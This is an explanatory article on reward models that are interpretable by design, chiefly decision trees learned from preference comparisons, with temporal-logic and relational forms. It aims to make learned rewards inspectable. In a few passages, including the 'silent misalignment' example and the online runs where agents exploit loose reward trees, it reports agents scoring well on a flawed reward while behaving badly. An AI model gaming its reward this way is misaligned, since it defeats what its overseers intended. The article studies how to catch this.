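# Reward models that are interpretable by design: decision trees, temporal-logic formulas and relational inverse reinforcement learning

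## What a reward model is, and what makes one interpretable by design

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward model, which a computer learns from data about what people want, gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number, higher for better. Most reward models are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers what it rewards. Since about 2015, a small line of research has built reward models that are interpretable by design, meaning that they are restricted to a form a person can read: a small decision tree, a formula of temporal logic, or a rule about objects and the relations among them.

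### States, actions, rewards and returns

Picture a robot on a grid of eight cells.

```
start   floor   lava    food
floor   floor   floor   floor
```

The state is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, which here is just the cell the robot stands in. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state ("in the top left corner, go right"), and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward function gives a number to each step: say +5 for stepping onto the food, which ends the run, −5 for stepping into lava, and −1 for stepping onto plain floor, so that the robot has a reason to hurry. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. (Many algorithms count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones. The plain sum will do here.)

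If the robot goes straight across, it crosses floor, lava and food, for a return of −1 − 5 + 5 = −1. If it detours through the bottom row, it crosses four floor cells before the food, for a return of −4 + 5 = +1. Wasting two steps on the detour adds two floor cells and lowers the return to −1. Training adjusts the policy towards the highest return, so a well-trained robot takes the detour without wasted steps.

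### Where the numbers come from

The reward for this grid is easy to write down. Writing one for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg is much harder, because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used these two examples to argue for learning rewards.

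One source of data is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recordings of an expert doing a task and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. Many reward functions always fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal, so every IRL method needs a further rule for choosing among them. IRL also needs an expert who can do the task, which is awkward if the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's.

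Preference labels require less of people. Someone watches two trajectories, or two short clips, and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Their contractors took three to five seconds on the average comparison, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Much of the later research replaces the human with an oracle, a program that knows the true reward. This makes experiments easier to run and lets researchers check the learned reward against the true one. But Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) concede in *Reward Learning with Trees* that the perfectly rational oracle in their own experiments is not a realistic human.

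Both kinds of data can lead to causal confusion, where the model rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A model that learns from this driver may reward braking when the indicator is on, even though the indicator was never the reason for braking.

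### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "this one is better" to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Write G(A) for the return of trajectory A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in returns. On the grid, the detour returns +1 and the straight route −1, so the difference is 2 and the probability that a person prefers the detour is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this function to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

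To learn the rewards, the algorithm starts with a guess, uses the formula to compute the probability of each label people gave, and adjusts the rewards to make those labels more probable. The penalty for a label is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.13 if the person preferred the detour and 2.13 if they preferred the lava. The straight route and the dawdling robot both return −1, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Most people would rather the robot be slow than burnt, and if their labels consistently favour the slow one, fitting will lower the reward for lava. At −8, the model would give the slow robot a 95% chance of being preferred.

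The formula uses only differences in return, so adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction when the clips have equal length. A leaf's value in a learned reward therefore matters in comparison with the other leaves' values, and whether it is positive or negative means little.

Christiano and colleagues modified this model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This would lower the 0.88 above to 0.84. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) used Thurstone's older model, which has a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Bewley and colleagues later switched to Bradley-Terry and found that the change made little difference.

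### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

The reward model described so far could be any kind of function, but the default is a deep network. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) point out that with such a network, people often have to finish the resource-intensive process of training an agent before they can tell whether the reward matched what they wanted.

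Bewley and Lecue call a reward function intrinsically interpretable if its builders made it human-readable by constraining its functional form. They choose the form, such as a tree, formula or rule, before the algorithm learns from data. The agent then trains on the learned tree, formula or rule itself, so the explanation can't differ from the reward function it explains.

Post hoc methods, by contrast, start with a finished model that nobody can read and compute an explanation of it. Michaud and colleagues combined saliency maps, which mark the inputs to which the output is most sensitive, with counterfactual probes, which are invented inputs that test a guess about the model. They trained a network to predict a reward from pictures of a gridworld before and after a move. The reward was 1 if the agent covered the goal block and 0 otherwise. The saliency map showed that the output depended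 almost entirely on the picture after the move, though the true rule also needs the picture before it to locate the goal. So they guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they erased the block from the picture to test this, the output was close to 1. When the picture had two goal blocks and the agent was on top of one, the output was close to 0.

This clever investigation revealed a reward that would send an agent straight to any object that destroys goals, but it relied on a hunch and a set of handmade pictures. Agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a grid with two goals. Kalra and Brown use the term "silent misalignment" for cases like this, where the reward is wrong but the behaviour looks fine.

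Saliency maps without that second step deserve less trust. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use them to explain game-playing agents and found the explanations often unfalsifiable and highly subjective. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes another post hoc method, which automates the probing. Its algorithm takes a stretch of behaviour, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward of each. Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network standing in for a human reader. After 800 such pairs, the network's predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at best, which is much better than guessing but still well short of understanding the reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing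 Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a finished reward into a simpler equivalent before plotting it. For language models, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes tracing an unsatisfactory answer to the training comparisons that contributed to its high reward.

One can also fit a decision tree to a finished network and read the tree, but this is still post hoc interpretation. Michaud and colleagues object to an earlier method of this kind because the network may have failures that the simplified copy misses, and the agent trains on the network.

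Some recent reward models are only partly interpretable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) passes a language model's internal activity through a layer of sparse features, each meant to stand for one concept, and computes the reward from those features. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reward into concepts that people have helped to label. In both cases, a person can read how the concepts produce the reward, but not how the neural network decides how strongly each concept is present.

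Decision trees can be uninterpretable too. Bewley and colleagues regard a tree with about 20 leaves as readily interpretable, but one with thousands of leaves is no use to a reader, and neither is a small tree whose tests refer to individual pixels.

### What the agent seeks and what it does

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning is about policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action, with no separate category for reward functions.

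There is a decent argument for reading the reward function instead of the policy. It describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which often takes far less space than describing what the agent does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of stacking toy blocks into one tower, which takes a non-trivial policy even though the reward is simply 1 if all the blocks are stacked and 0 if not. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen, since agents may grow more complicated quickly and human objectives slowly if at all. Reward functions also transfer better to changed environments. On the grid, a policy is a list of arrows, one per cell, that goes out of date if somebody moves the lava, while the reward function stays the same.

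But people can't always predict what an agent will do from a readable reward alone. Suppose the detour were longer, with eight floor cells before the food. Its return would be −3, the straight route would still return −1, and the best policy would walk through the lava. The reward for lava is four lower than for floor, so an agent should cross it to save more than four steps. Someone could work this out from the three reward values if they thought to do the sum, but not from watching the robot on the small grid. Training can also fail to produce a good policy for a sensible reward, which is why Michaud and colleagues want people to examine policies too.

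### One task in three forms

The table writes the food-and-lava task in each of the three readable forms and scores the three routes with it.

| Form | The task | Detour | Straight across | Dawdling detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Lava? If yes, −5. If no: food? If yes, +5; if no, −1. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Temporal formula | (always not lava) and (eventually food) | true | false | true |
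| Relational rule | For any X: on(robot, X) and lava(X) gives −5; on(robot, X) and food(X) gives +5; otherwise −1. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The tree has three leaves, one for each reward, and its tests use features of a single step. In Bewley and Lecue's trees, each test compares one number in the state or action with a threshold. The return is the number of steps in each leaf times that leaf's reward, summed over the leaves. The detour has no steps in the lava leaf, one in the food leaf and four in the floor leaf, so its return is 0 × (−5) + 1 × 5 + 4 × (−1) = 1. This sum ignores the order of the steps, so the tree could not express a requirement that the robot drink before eating unless somebody added a feature such as "has already drunk".

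Temporal logic is designed to express the order of events. The formula in the table uses two atomic propositions, lava and food, each true or false in a given state, and the formula itself is true or false of a whole trajectory. "Not food until water" would express the requirement to drink before eating. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) used temporal logic in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* in response to criticism that the reward functions from IRL are hard to explain and cannot represent complex temporal goals. As the table's last column shows, the formula specifies a slightly different task from the tree, because it never allows the agent to enter lava to save time and doesn't penalize delay. It also doesn't assign a number to each step, so someone has to convert it into rewards before an agent can train on it, typically with an automaton that tracks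 progress.

The relational rule gives the same scores as the tree and has no advantage on a grid this small. It describes a state by the relations that currently hold among objects, and X can stand for any object, so the rule is the same for one patch of lava or forty. This matters more when the goal is itself a relation among objects, as with the blocks, where "every block is on the floor" means the same thing for five blocks as for fifteen. The forms can also overlap. Munzer and colleagues, for example, learned a reward from demonstrations in the form of a decision tree with relational tests at its nodes.

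Whether interpretable reward models are worth using depends on how much performance they lose and whether reading them helps, both of which experiments can test. A three-leaf tree can output only three different rewards, while a network can make fine distinctions between steps, and Wehner and colleagues give the risk of worse performance as their reason for preferring post hoc methods. Bewley and colleagues measured a "variable performance hit" from switching to trees, though Kalra and Brown often found performance comparable to that of networks. A diagram that agrees with what everyone already believed is weak evidence that reading the reward helps. The evidence is stronger when a reader finds an error that the agent's behaviour did not reveal, preferably without knowing the true reward beforehand.

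## Decision trees with threshold tests, learned from comparisons

In the reward trees of Bewley and Lecue, every threshold test has the form "feature d is at least c", where the features are the numbers that make up the state and the action. At each test, a step goes right if it passes and left if it fails, until it reaches a leaf. Each test cuts the space along one feature, so every leaf covers a rectangle if there are two features and a box if there are more.

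Bewley and Lecue built a simple maze called FoodLava to make this easy to see. The agent moves around a square ten units wide with two walls in it. Each step in the food region (x and y both at least 8) earns +1, each step in the lava (x up to 3) earns −1, and all other steps earn 0. As a tree, ignoring the exact boundary of the lava, this is

```
x ≥ 8?
  yes: y ≥ 8?
         yes: +1   (food)
         no:   0
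  no:  x ≥ 3?
         yes:  0
         no:  −1   (lava)
```

As with the tree for the grid, the return depends only on how many steps fall into each leaf. With $n_l$ for the number of steps in leaf l and $r_l$ for that leaf's reward,

$$G = \sum_l n_l\, r_l$$

The learning algorithm has to find the tests and the leaf rewards from a set of trajectories and some preference labels, without access to the values +1, 0 and −1.

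### Why gradient descent cannot find the tests

People train neural networks by gradient descent, which means changing every number in the model slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This doesn't work for threshold tests. Suppose the algorithm moves the threshold in "x ≥ 8" to 8.01. Unless some recorded step has an x between 8 and 8.01, every step stays in its leaf, so the predicted returns and the error don't change. If there is such a step, it moves to another leaf and the error jumps. The slope of the error is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The choice of which feature to test has no slope, because it is a choice from a list.

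Searching through all trees would take far too long, so Bewley and Lecue split the problem into four stages and solve each one approximately. Each stage is fairly simple, but Kalra and Brown later called the whole procedure complex and gave that as their reason for building trees that gradient descent can train. Bewley and colleagues kept all four stages and changed some details.

### Stage one: a return for each trajectory

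The first stage ignores what happens inside a trajectory and estimates one number for it, its return g. Bewley and Lecue use labels between 0.1 and 0.9, where 0.9 means that trajectory i was clearly better than trajectory j and 0.5 means that there was nothing to choose between them. Thurstone's model turns each label into a difference in return using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. A label of 0.5 becomes a difference of 0, and a label of 0.9 becomes a difference of 1.28. (A label of 1 would require an infinite difference, hence the cap at 0.9.) The algorithm then finds the returns that come closest to matching all the differences:

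$$\min_g \sum_{(i,j)} \left[\Phi^{-1}(y_{ij}) - (g_i - g_j)\right]^2$$

Suppose someone clearly prefers the first of three trajectories to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third. All three differences should be 1.28, which is impossible because the first two have to add up to the third. The best compromise has differences of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.71.

If trajectories in two groups are never compared with each other, the comparisons don't determine how much better one group is than the other. Bewley and Lecue avoid this by requiring every new pair to include a trajectory that already has a label.

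They had first tried the Bradley-Terry model for this stage, but it put most returns close to zero and a few of them several orders of magnitude higher, and a single wrong label often reshuffled the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues went back to Bradley-Terry but fitted it by gradient descent and rescaled the results so that either the lowest or the highest return is zero. All the leaf rewards then have the same sign. The sign matters when an episode can end early, because positive rewards at every step give the agent a reason to prolong the episode, while negative rewards give it a reason to end it.

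### Stage two: sharing the return among the steps

A return of 4 doesn't reveal which steps deserved it. Bewley and Lecue make the weakest assumption they can and share it evenly. If trajectory i has $T_i$ steps, each step gets $g_i/T_i$, and a leaf's reward is the average share of all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

$n_{il}$ is the number of steps in trajectory i that fall in leaf l. For example, suppose trajectories P and Q have four steps each, and the tree has two leaves, A and B.

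| Trajectory | Estimated return | Share per step | Steps in A | Steps in B | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 |

Leaf A holds three steps worth 1 and one step worth 0, so its reward is 0.75. Leaf B holds one step worth 1 and three worth 0, so its reward is 0.25. The tree still ranks P above Q, but the difference in their total rewards has shrunk from 4 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted chance that someone prefers P falls from 98% to 73%. The difference shrinks because P's one step in leaf B raises the reward for B, which holds most of Q's steps, and Q's one step in A lowers the reward for A.

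The tree's predictions don't always preserve the order. Suppose P has only one step in A, Q has two, and a third trajectory with a return of 8 spends all four of its steps in A. The third trajectory raises the estimated reward for A so much that the tree predicts 3.8 for Q and 3.1 for P.

An obvious alternative for the original pair is to solve for the rewards that reproduce both returns exactly, which are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting all the leaf rewards by least squares, but the results were brittle. A leaf could get an enormous reward if only one very good trajectory had passed through it, even for a single step.

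A second example shows why this choice is hard. One trajectory spends three steps in a corridor and one on the food, with a return of 4, and another spends all four steps in the corridor, with a return of 0. The exact solution correctly gives 0 to the corridor and 4 to the food. But if the fourth step had been in an irrelevant corner that the good trajectory happened to cross, the exact solution would have given the 4 to the corner. Even sharing gives 1 to the food (or the corner) and 0.43 to the corridor. It never gives a leaf more than the best trajectory earned per step, so one odd step can't distort the rewards much, but it also rewards the agent for being in places that good trajectories pass through on their way to something good.

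Bewley and Lecue also tried TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video game players from the results of team matches. They treated leaves as players, trajectories as teams, and the time spent in a leaf as a player's time on the field. This produced robust and plausible rewards for a fixed tree. But every candidate split changes the number of leaves, so they would have had to redo the whole calculation for each candidate, taking seconds each time.

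### Stage three: growing the tree

The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold that could change how the recorded data is divided. It makes the best split and repeats until it reaches a limit of 100 leaves. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow a better split later.

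The two papers differ on what makes a split the best. Bewley and Lecue choose the one that most reduces the spread of the shares within leaves, measured by the sum over all leaves of

$$\text{RSS}_l = \sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i} - r_l\right)^2$$

This is the standard criterion for regression trees, from the CART algorithm, so they could use existing, very fast software. In the example with P and Q, a single leaf would hold four steps worth 1 and four worth 0, so its reward would be 0.5 and its spread 2. Splitting it into A and B reduces the spread to 1.5.

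Bewley and colleagues objected that the variance criterion is only loosely related to the real aim, predicting people's preferences. Their alternative counts the labels that the tree gets wrong, with a tie counting as wrong, and chooses the split that removes the most errors. The single leaf predicts a return of 2 for both P and Q, which is a tie and therefore one error. The split removes that error, so the tree stops growing. Under the variance criterion the tree would keep growing, because further splits could still separate P's steps from Q's and reduce the variance to zero. Those splits could use any feature that distinguishes the two trajectories, even one unrelated to why P was better.

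They compared the criteria on three simulated flying tasks, using an oracle and ten runs per task. They measured how much performance the agent lost by training on the tree instead of the true reward, on a scale where a random policy loses 100%. The median losses were 28%, 13% and 6% with the variance criterion, and 12%, 4% and 5% with the criterion that counts errors directly. The variance trees also tended to grow quickly while there were few labels and then level off or shrink, whereas the other trees grew more gradually, which suggests less overfitting. A third criterion, based on the probabilities of the labels instead of a plain count, took much longer to compute and overfitted more.

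### Stage four: pruning

A tree with 100 leaves would fit the labels closely and be of little use to a reader. So the algorithm removes splits one at a time until only one leaf is left, and keeps whichever tree along the way has the lowest value of

$$\text{loss} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}$$

Bewley and Lecue remove the most recent split first and measure loss as the squared error in the predicted preferences. Bewley and colleagues prune the split whose removal does the least harm, and their loss is again the number of wrong predictions. An extra leaf is worth keeping only if it reduces the loss by more than the penalty α, which Bewley and Lecue set to 0.01. They found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this number. To avoid cherry-picking, they used the same value in all their experiments, so tuning it for each task might have given better results.

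When new labels arrive, the algorithm repeats all four stages. Bewley and Lecue kept growing the current tree, but Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in bad early splits, so they grow a new tree from scratch each time. The tests still tend to change less over time, since each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the total.

### Which pairs to ask about

With a hundred trajectories there are 4,950 possible pairs, and nobody wants to label them all. Bewley and Lecue choose pairs using upper confidence bounds, which are deliberately optimistic estimates. For each leaf, the algorithm keeps the variance $v_l$ of the shares as well as their average, and it scores trajectory i as

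$$u_i = \sum_l n_{il}\, r_l + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_l n_{il}^2\, v_l}$$

With λ = 2, this is the predicted return plus two standard deviations. In the earlier example, both leaves have a variance of 0.19, so P scores 2.5 + 2.7 = 5.2 and Q scores 1.5 + 2.7 = 4.2. The algorithm is more likely to show the labeller a pair if the sum of its two scores is higher.

Trajectories score highly if their estimated reward is uncertain or high. Labels on uncertain trajectories are informative, while labels on those with high estimates can expose overestimated rewards, which an agent would seek out. Labelling trajectories with high estimates also helps the tree distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, so that the agent is less likely to get stuck at the former. These reasons are sensible, but Bewley and Lecue did not test how much active choice helps by running the experiments without it. Bewley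 and colleagues dropped it and found that comparing each new trajectory with randomly chosen older ones worked well enough.

Offline learning uses a fixed set of trajectories collected beforehand. The algorithm learns a tree from labels on this set, and then an agent trains on the finished tree. In online learning, the agent trains on the current version of the tree while the labeller judges its newest trajectories. If the agent finds a silly way to score well, the labeller will see it and can mark it down.

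Online learning with a constant rate of labelling is biased towards early trajectories, which collect more labels because they are available for longer. Bewley and Lecue correct this by increasing the size of successive batches of labels. For 600 labels on 100 trajectories, with a batch after every ten trajectories, their formula gives 5 labels in the first batch and 115 in the last.

### The experiments of 2022

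Bewley and Lecue tested the algorithm in four environments. In Pendulum, a classic control problem, the agent has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. In LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. The other two were FoodLava and a driving task called RoboCar. Each experiment used 600 to 620 labels, which would take a person about an hour at ten labels a minute.

The offline experiments used recordings of everything a "pilot" agent did while it trained on the true reward. An oracle labelled pairs of these recordings. Separately, 62 people answered an online survey in which they watched pairs of videos side by side and rated their preference from 0 to 10, with ten pairs per environment. The participants never saw the true reward. The videos looped as a precaution, because people who watch a clip once tend to give extra weight to its end and its most intense moments, and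 the tree is learned on the assumption that they weigh every step equally.

The table leaves out RoboCar, where the agent matched the pilot with oracle labels and failed with human ones.

| Environment | Oracle, offline | 62 people, offline | Oracle, online | One person, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | as good as the pilot | slightly below the oracle result | slightly better than offline | not tested |
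| LunarLander | slightly below the pilot | slightly below the oracle result | slightly worse than offline | crashed, then close to the pilot in a second run |
| FoodLava | slightly below the pilot | failed | slightly better than offline | stopped short of the food, then close to the pilot in a second run |

The trees that worked make sense when their leaves are drawn as rectangles. With the survey labels, the LunarLander tree gave high rewards in a column above the landing zone, and the Pendulum tree gave them when the pole was upright and moving slowly. In one online FoodLava run with an oracle, chosen at random from five, the most rewarding leaf began at x = 7.95 and y = 8.06, close to the food's true starting point of x = 8 and y = 8. That tree had nine leaves, although four were enough to represent the true reward.

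In FoodLava with human labels, the agent got through most of the maze but had no reason to continue to the food, because one large leaf assigned a high reward to the whole upper third of the square. Bewley and Lecue suspect causal confusion. Most of the pilot's trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so dividing credit evenly gave the approach nearly as much credit as the food. This is the same problem as in the corridor example, except that here the tree never separated the approach from the food.

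It can't be the whole explanation, since the oracle labelled recordings from the same pilot and the tree learned from its labels was only slightly off (the best leaf was a little too tall, and the agent sometimes stopped just below the food). Unlike the oracle, the people surveyed don't judge exactly by the true reward. The algorithm also couldn't choose the survey's pairs actively, because Bewley and Lecue only updated the tree after all the answers had come in. They think active choice would have helped, but nobody has separated the effects of these two differences.

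The human survey succeeded in two of the four environments, but Bewley and Lecue's summary lists it among the successes without this qualification. Each offline result also rests on a single learned tree. Bewley and Lecue trained five agents per environment, but all five used the same tree, so the spread among them doesn't measure how much the tree would change with a different set of labels.

In the online experiment with a human, one of the two authors did the labelling. In the first runs, the tree stopped changing after 100 episodes while the agent kept training. The agent quickly did well according to the tree, but its true performance then slowly got worse. Bewley and Lecue call these rewards "loose". In FoodLava, the best leaf contained the food but extended past its edges, so the agent sometimes stopped outside it. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any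 speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. The labeller could have marked such behaviour down while the tree was still changing, but after that the agent was free to exploit the tree's errors.

The second runs spread the same number of labels over more of the training, covering 300 of 400 episodes in FoodLava and 190 of 200 in LunarLander. The best leaf in FoodLava shrank to fit inside the food. The new LunarLander tree penalized descending faster than 0.55 and rewarded descending slowly, which produced soft landings. Performance nearly matched the pilot's and no longer dropped off. This is encouraging, but there was only one run of each kind, and by the second run the labeller knew what had gone wrong in the first.

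None of the trees learned from human labels tested an action. People seem to have judged where the agent was and how it was moving rather than which controls it used, although Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalizing from this.

### Trees for finding the best option

In preferential Bayesian optimization, a related problem, a program tries to find the option a person likes best using as few comparisons as possible. The options might be dishes or medical treatments, each described by a few features. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options have similar values and is hard to interpret. *DT-PBO* (2025), by a Dutch group, replaces it with a decision tree. No agent trains on the result, and each option falls into a single leaf, whereas a trajectory passes through many, so there is no return to divide among steps. The group could therefore skip the first two stages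 and grow the tree directly from the comparisons.

For a candidate split, each comparison counts +1 if the winner falls on the right and the loser on the left, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both fall on the same side. The score of the split is the size of the average:

$$S = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\right|$$

If a split puts six of ten winners to the right of their losers and one to the left, and keeps the other three pairs together, its score is |6 − 1|/10 = 0.5. A perfect split would score 1. Like the criterion of Bewley and colleagues, this score is computed directly from the preferences, but it doesn't need leaf values.

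After a split, the algorithm ignores the pairs it has separated when it chooses splits further down, on the reasoning that the upper split has already accounted for those preferences. This is exact only if the upper split matters more than all the remaining differences between the two sides, and approximate otherwise. Ignoring these pairs also means that the tree eventually runs out of data and stops growing by itself. On a survey about breast cancer screening, keeping the separated pairs produced a much larger tree that was no better at predicting new choices (60% correct against 63%, with large variation between respondents).

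The leaf values come from all the comparisons, including the separated ones. With $f_{w_i}$ for the value of the winner's leaf and $f_{v_i}$ for the loser's, the algorithm minimizes

$$-\sum_i \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{f_{w_i} - f_{v_i}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}\sum_l f_l^2$$

The first term is Thurstone's model again. The second pulls all values towards zero, so that a leaf that has won every comparison doesn't get an infinite value. The tests are already fixed, so the problem is smooth and easy to solve. The program estimates how certain each value is from the curvature of the function around its minimum, and uses this to choose the next question. It picks the pair of leaves with the highest expected value for the better of the two, and draws one option at random from each leaf.

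To stand in for a person's taste, the group used eight standard mathematical functions with two to six features. Each method started with 20 comparisons and then made 200 queries. The tree did better than the Gaussian processes on three functions, about as well on three, and worse on the two smoothest. A run took 11 to 17 seconds with the tree, 1.5 to 7 minutes with an ordinary Gaussian process, and up to 73 minutes with a more exact one. Trees four to six levels deep were usually enough. With more than about seven features, the tree fell behind on some functions, partly because approximating a diagonal ridge takes many boxes.

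On a dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree predicted 89% of held-out comparisons correctly and the Gaussian process 90%. The other main test was deciding which of two patient messages a doctor should answer first. A language model turned each message and health record into features, and a tree learned from those. The tree was right 70% of the time on new messages, against 65% for the same language model deciding directly, though earlier researchers had reached 73% with a language model trained for the task. In *DT-PBO*'s tests with one feature left out at a time, accuracy fell furthest, to 52%, without the language model's rating of how much action a message called for. That is hardly better than guessing, so the tree depends heavily on the language model's judgement of urgency, which the tree doesn't explain.

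## Decision trees trained by gradient descent

A threshold test works well on a lander's speed or height but is of little use on an image, where each feature is the brightness of one pixel. Kalra and Brown (2023, revised 2024) wanted reward trees that could handle images and be trained all at once by gradient descent, without Bewley and Lecue's four stages. They used a differentiable decision tree (DDT), a design from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) by Frosst and Hinton, who used it to classify images.

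### Routing by probability

A node in a DDT doesn't send an input either left or right. It sends it both ways, with probabilities that add up to one. Node i has one weight for each feature, collected in the list $w_i$, and a constant $b_i$. The probability of going left is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The term $x \cdot w_i$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. β controls how sharp the decision is, and when it is very large, the node behaves almost like a threshold test.

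Replacing a threshold test with a sigmoid gives gradient descent the slope it needs. Suppose "x ≥ 8" becomes σ(x − 8). A step at x = 9 then passes with probability 0.731, and moving the threshold to 8.01 lowers this to 0.729. Every other step's probability changes a little too, so the error changes smoothly. Each node also uses all the features and training adjusts their weights, so the algorithm doesn't have to pick a feature from a list. But a test on a weighted sum of all the features is harder to read than "x ≥ 8".

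A tree of depth d has $2^d - 1$ internal nodes and $2^d$ leaves. The probability of reaching a leaf, $P^l(x)$, is the product of the probabilities along its path. In a tree of depth two, suppose the root sends an input left with probability 0.9, the node below it on the left does so with probability 0.7, and the one on the right with probability 0.2. The four leaves then have probabilities 0.63, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.08. The reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities:

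$$r(x) = \sum_l P^l(x)\, r_l$$

If the leaves are worth 1, 2, 0 and 3, the reward is 0.63 + 0.54 + 0 + 0.24 = 1.41.

Every node works directly on the original input, whereas the later layers of a neural network work on the output of earlier ones. A single weighted sum is a crude test for complicated pictures, so Kalra and Brown also built a convolutional node, itself a small neural network, which they used for Atari video games. Its input is four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The node slides small filters across the frames to pick up local patterns, shrinks the negative responses, then takes a weighted sum and applies σ.

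### Leaves and training

A leaf gives the same answer whatever the input, which is why Frosst and Hinton call their leaves "bigots". Kalra and Brown tried two kinds. For a preset leaf, the user lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. During training its reward is the average of the list under these probabilities. For an interpolated leaf, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a single proportion q:

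$$r_l = (1 - q)\,R_{\min} + q\,R_{\max}$$

Training adjusts all the weights and leaves together to fit the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model, using the same negative-logarithm loss as before (cross-entropy).

To see what this does to a node, take a tree with one node, β = 1, and leaves fixed at 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Someone prefers picture A to picture B, and the node currently sends A left with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. The difference in reward is 0.1, so the model gives A only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. Gradient descent changes the weight of pixel j in proportion to

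$$(1 - 0.525)\,\big(0.24\,A_j - 0.25\,B_j\big)$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the brightness of that pixel in the two pictures, and 0.24 and 0.25 are the slopes of σ at 0.6 and 0.5. The weight goes up if the pixel is clearly brighter in A and down if it is brighter in B. After thousands of comparisons, the weights form a rough picture of what separates preferred images from the others.

The user's choice of minimum and maximum reward limits how confident the model can be about a label. If each trajectory had only one step, a range of 0 to 1 would cap the predicted probability at 73%. Kalra and Brown used this range for the Atari games, pointing out that rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. Their Atari clips had 25 steps, so the cap was very close to 100%.

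### One leaf or all of them

Kalra and Brown train the tree on the weighted average, which is its soft output. Once training is over, they can also use the hard output, which is the value of the single most probable leaf. For the tree with one node and leaves worth 1 and 0, the two compare like this:

| Probability of going left | Soft output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
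| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

Only the hard output has a short explanation. A hard reward of 1 means that the input went left. A soft reward of 0.51 is 51% of one leaf plus 49% of the other, and in a tree of depth four, a soft reward mixes 16 leaves and depends on all 15 tests. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging the leaves made their classifier only slightly more accurate. They used the most probable leaf instead because the explanation of an average grows exponentially with depth.

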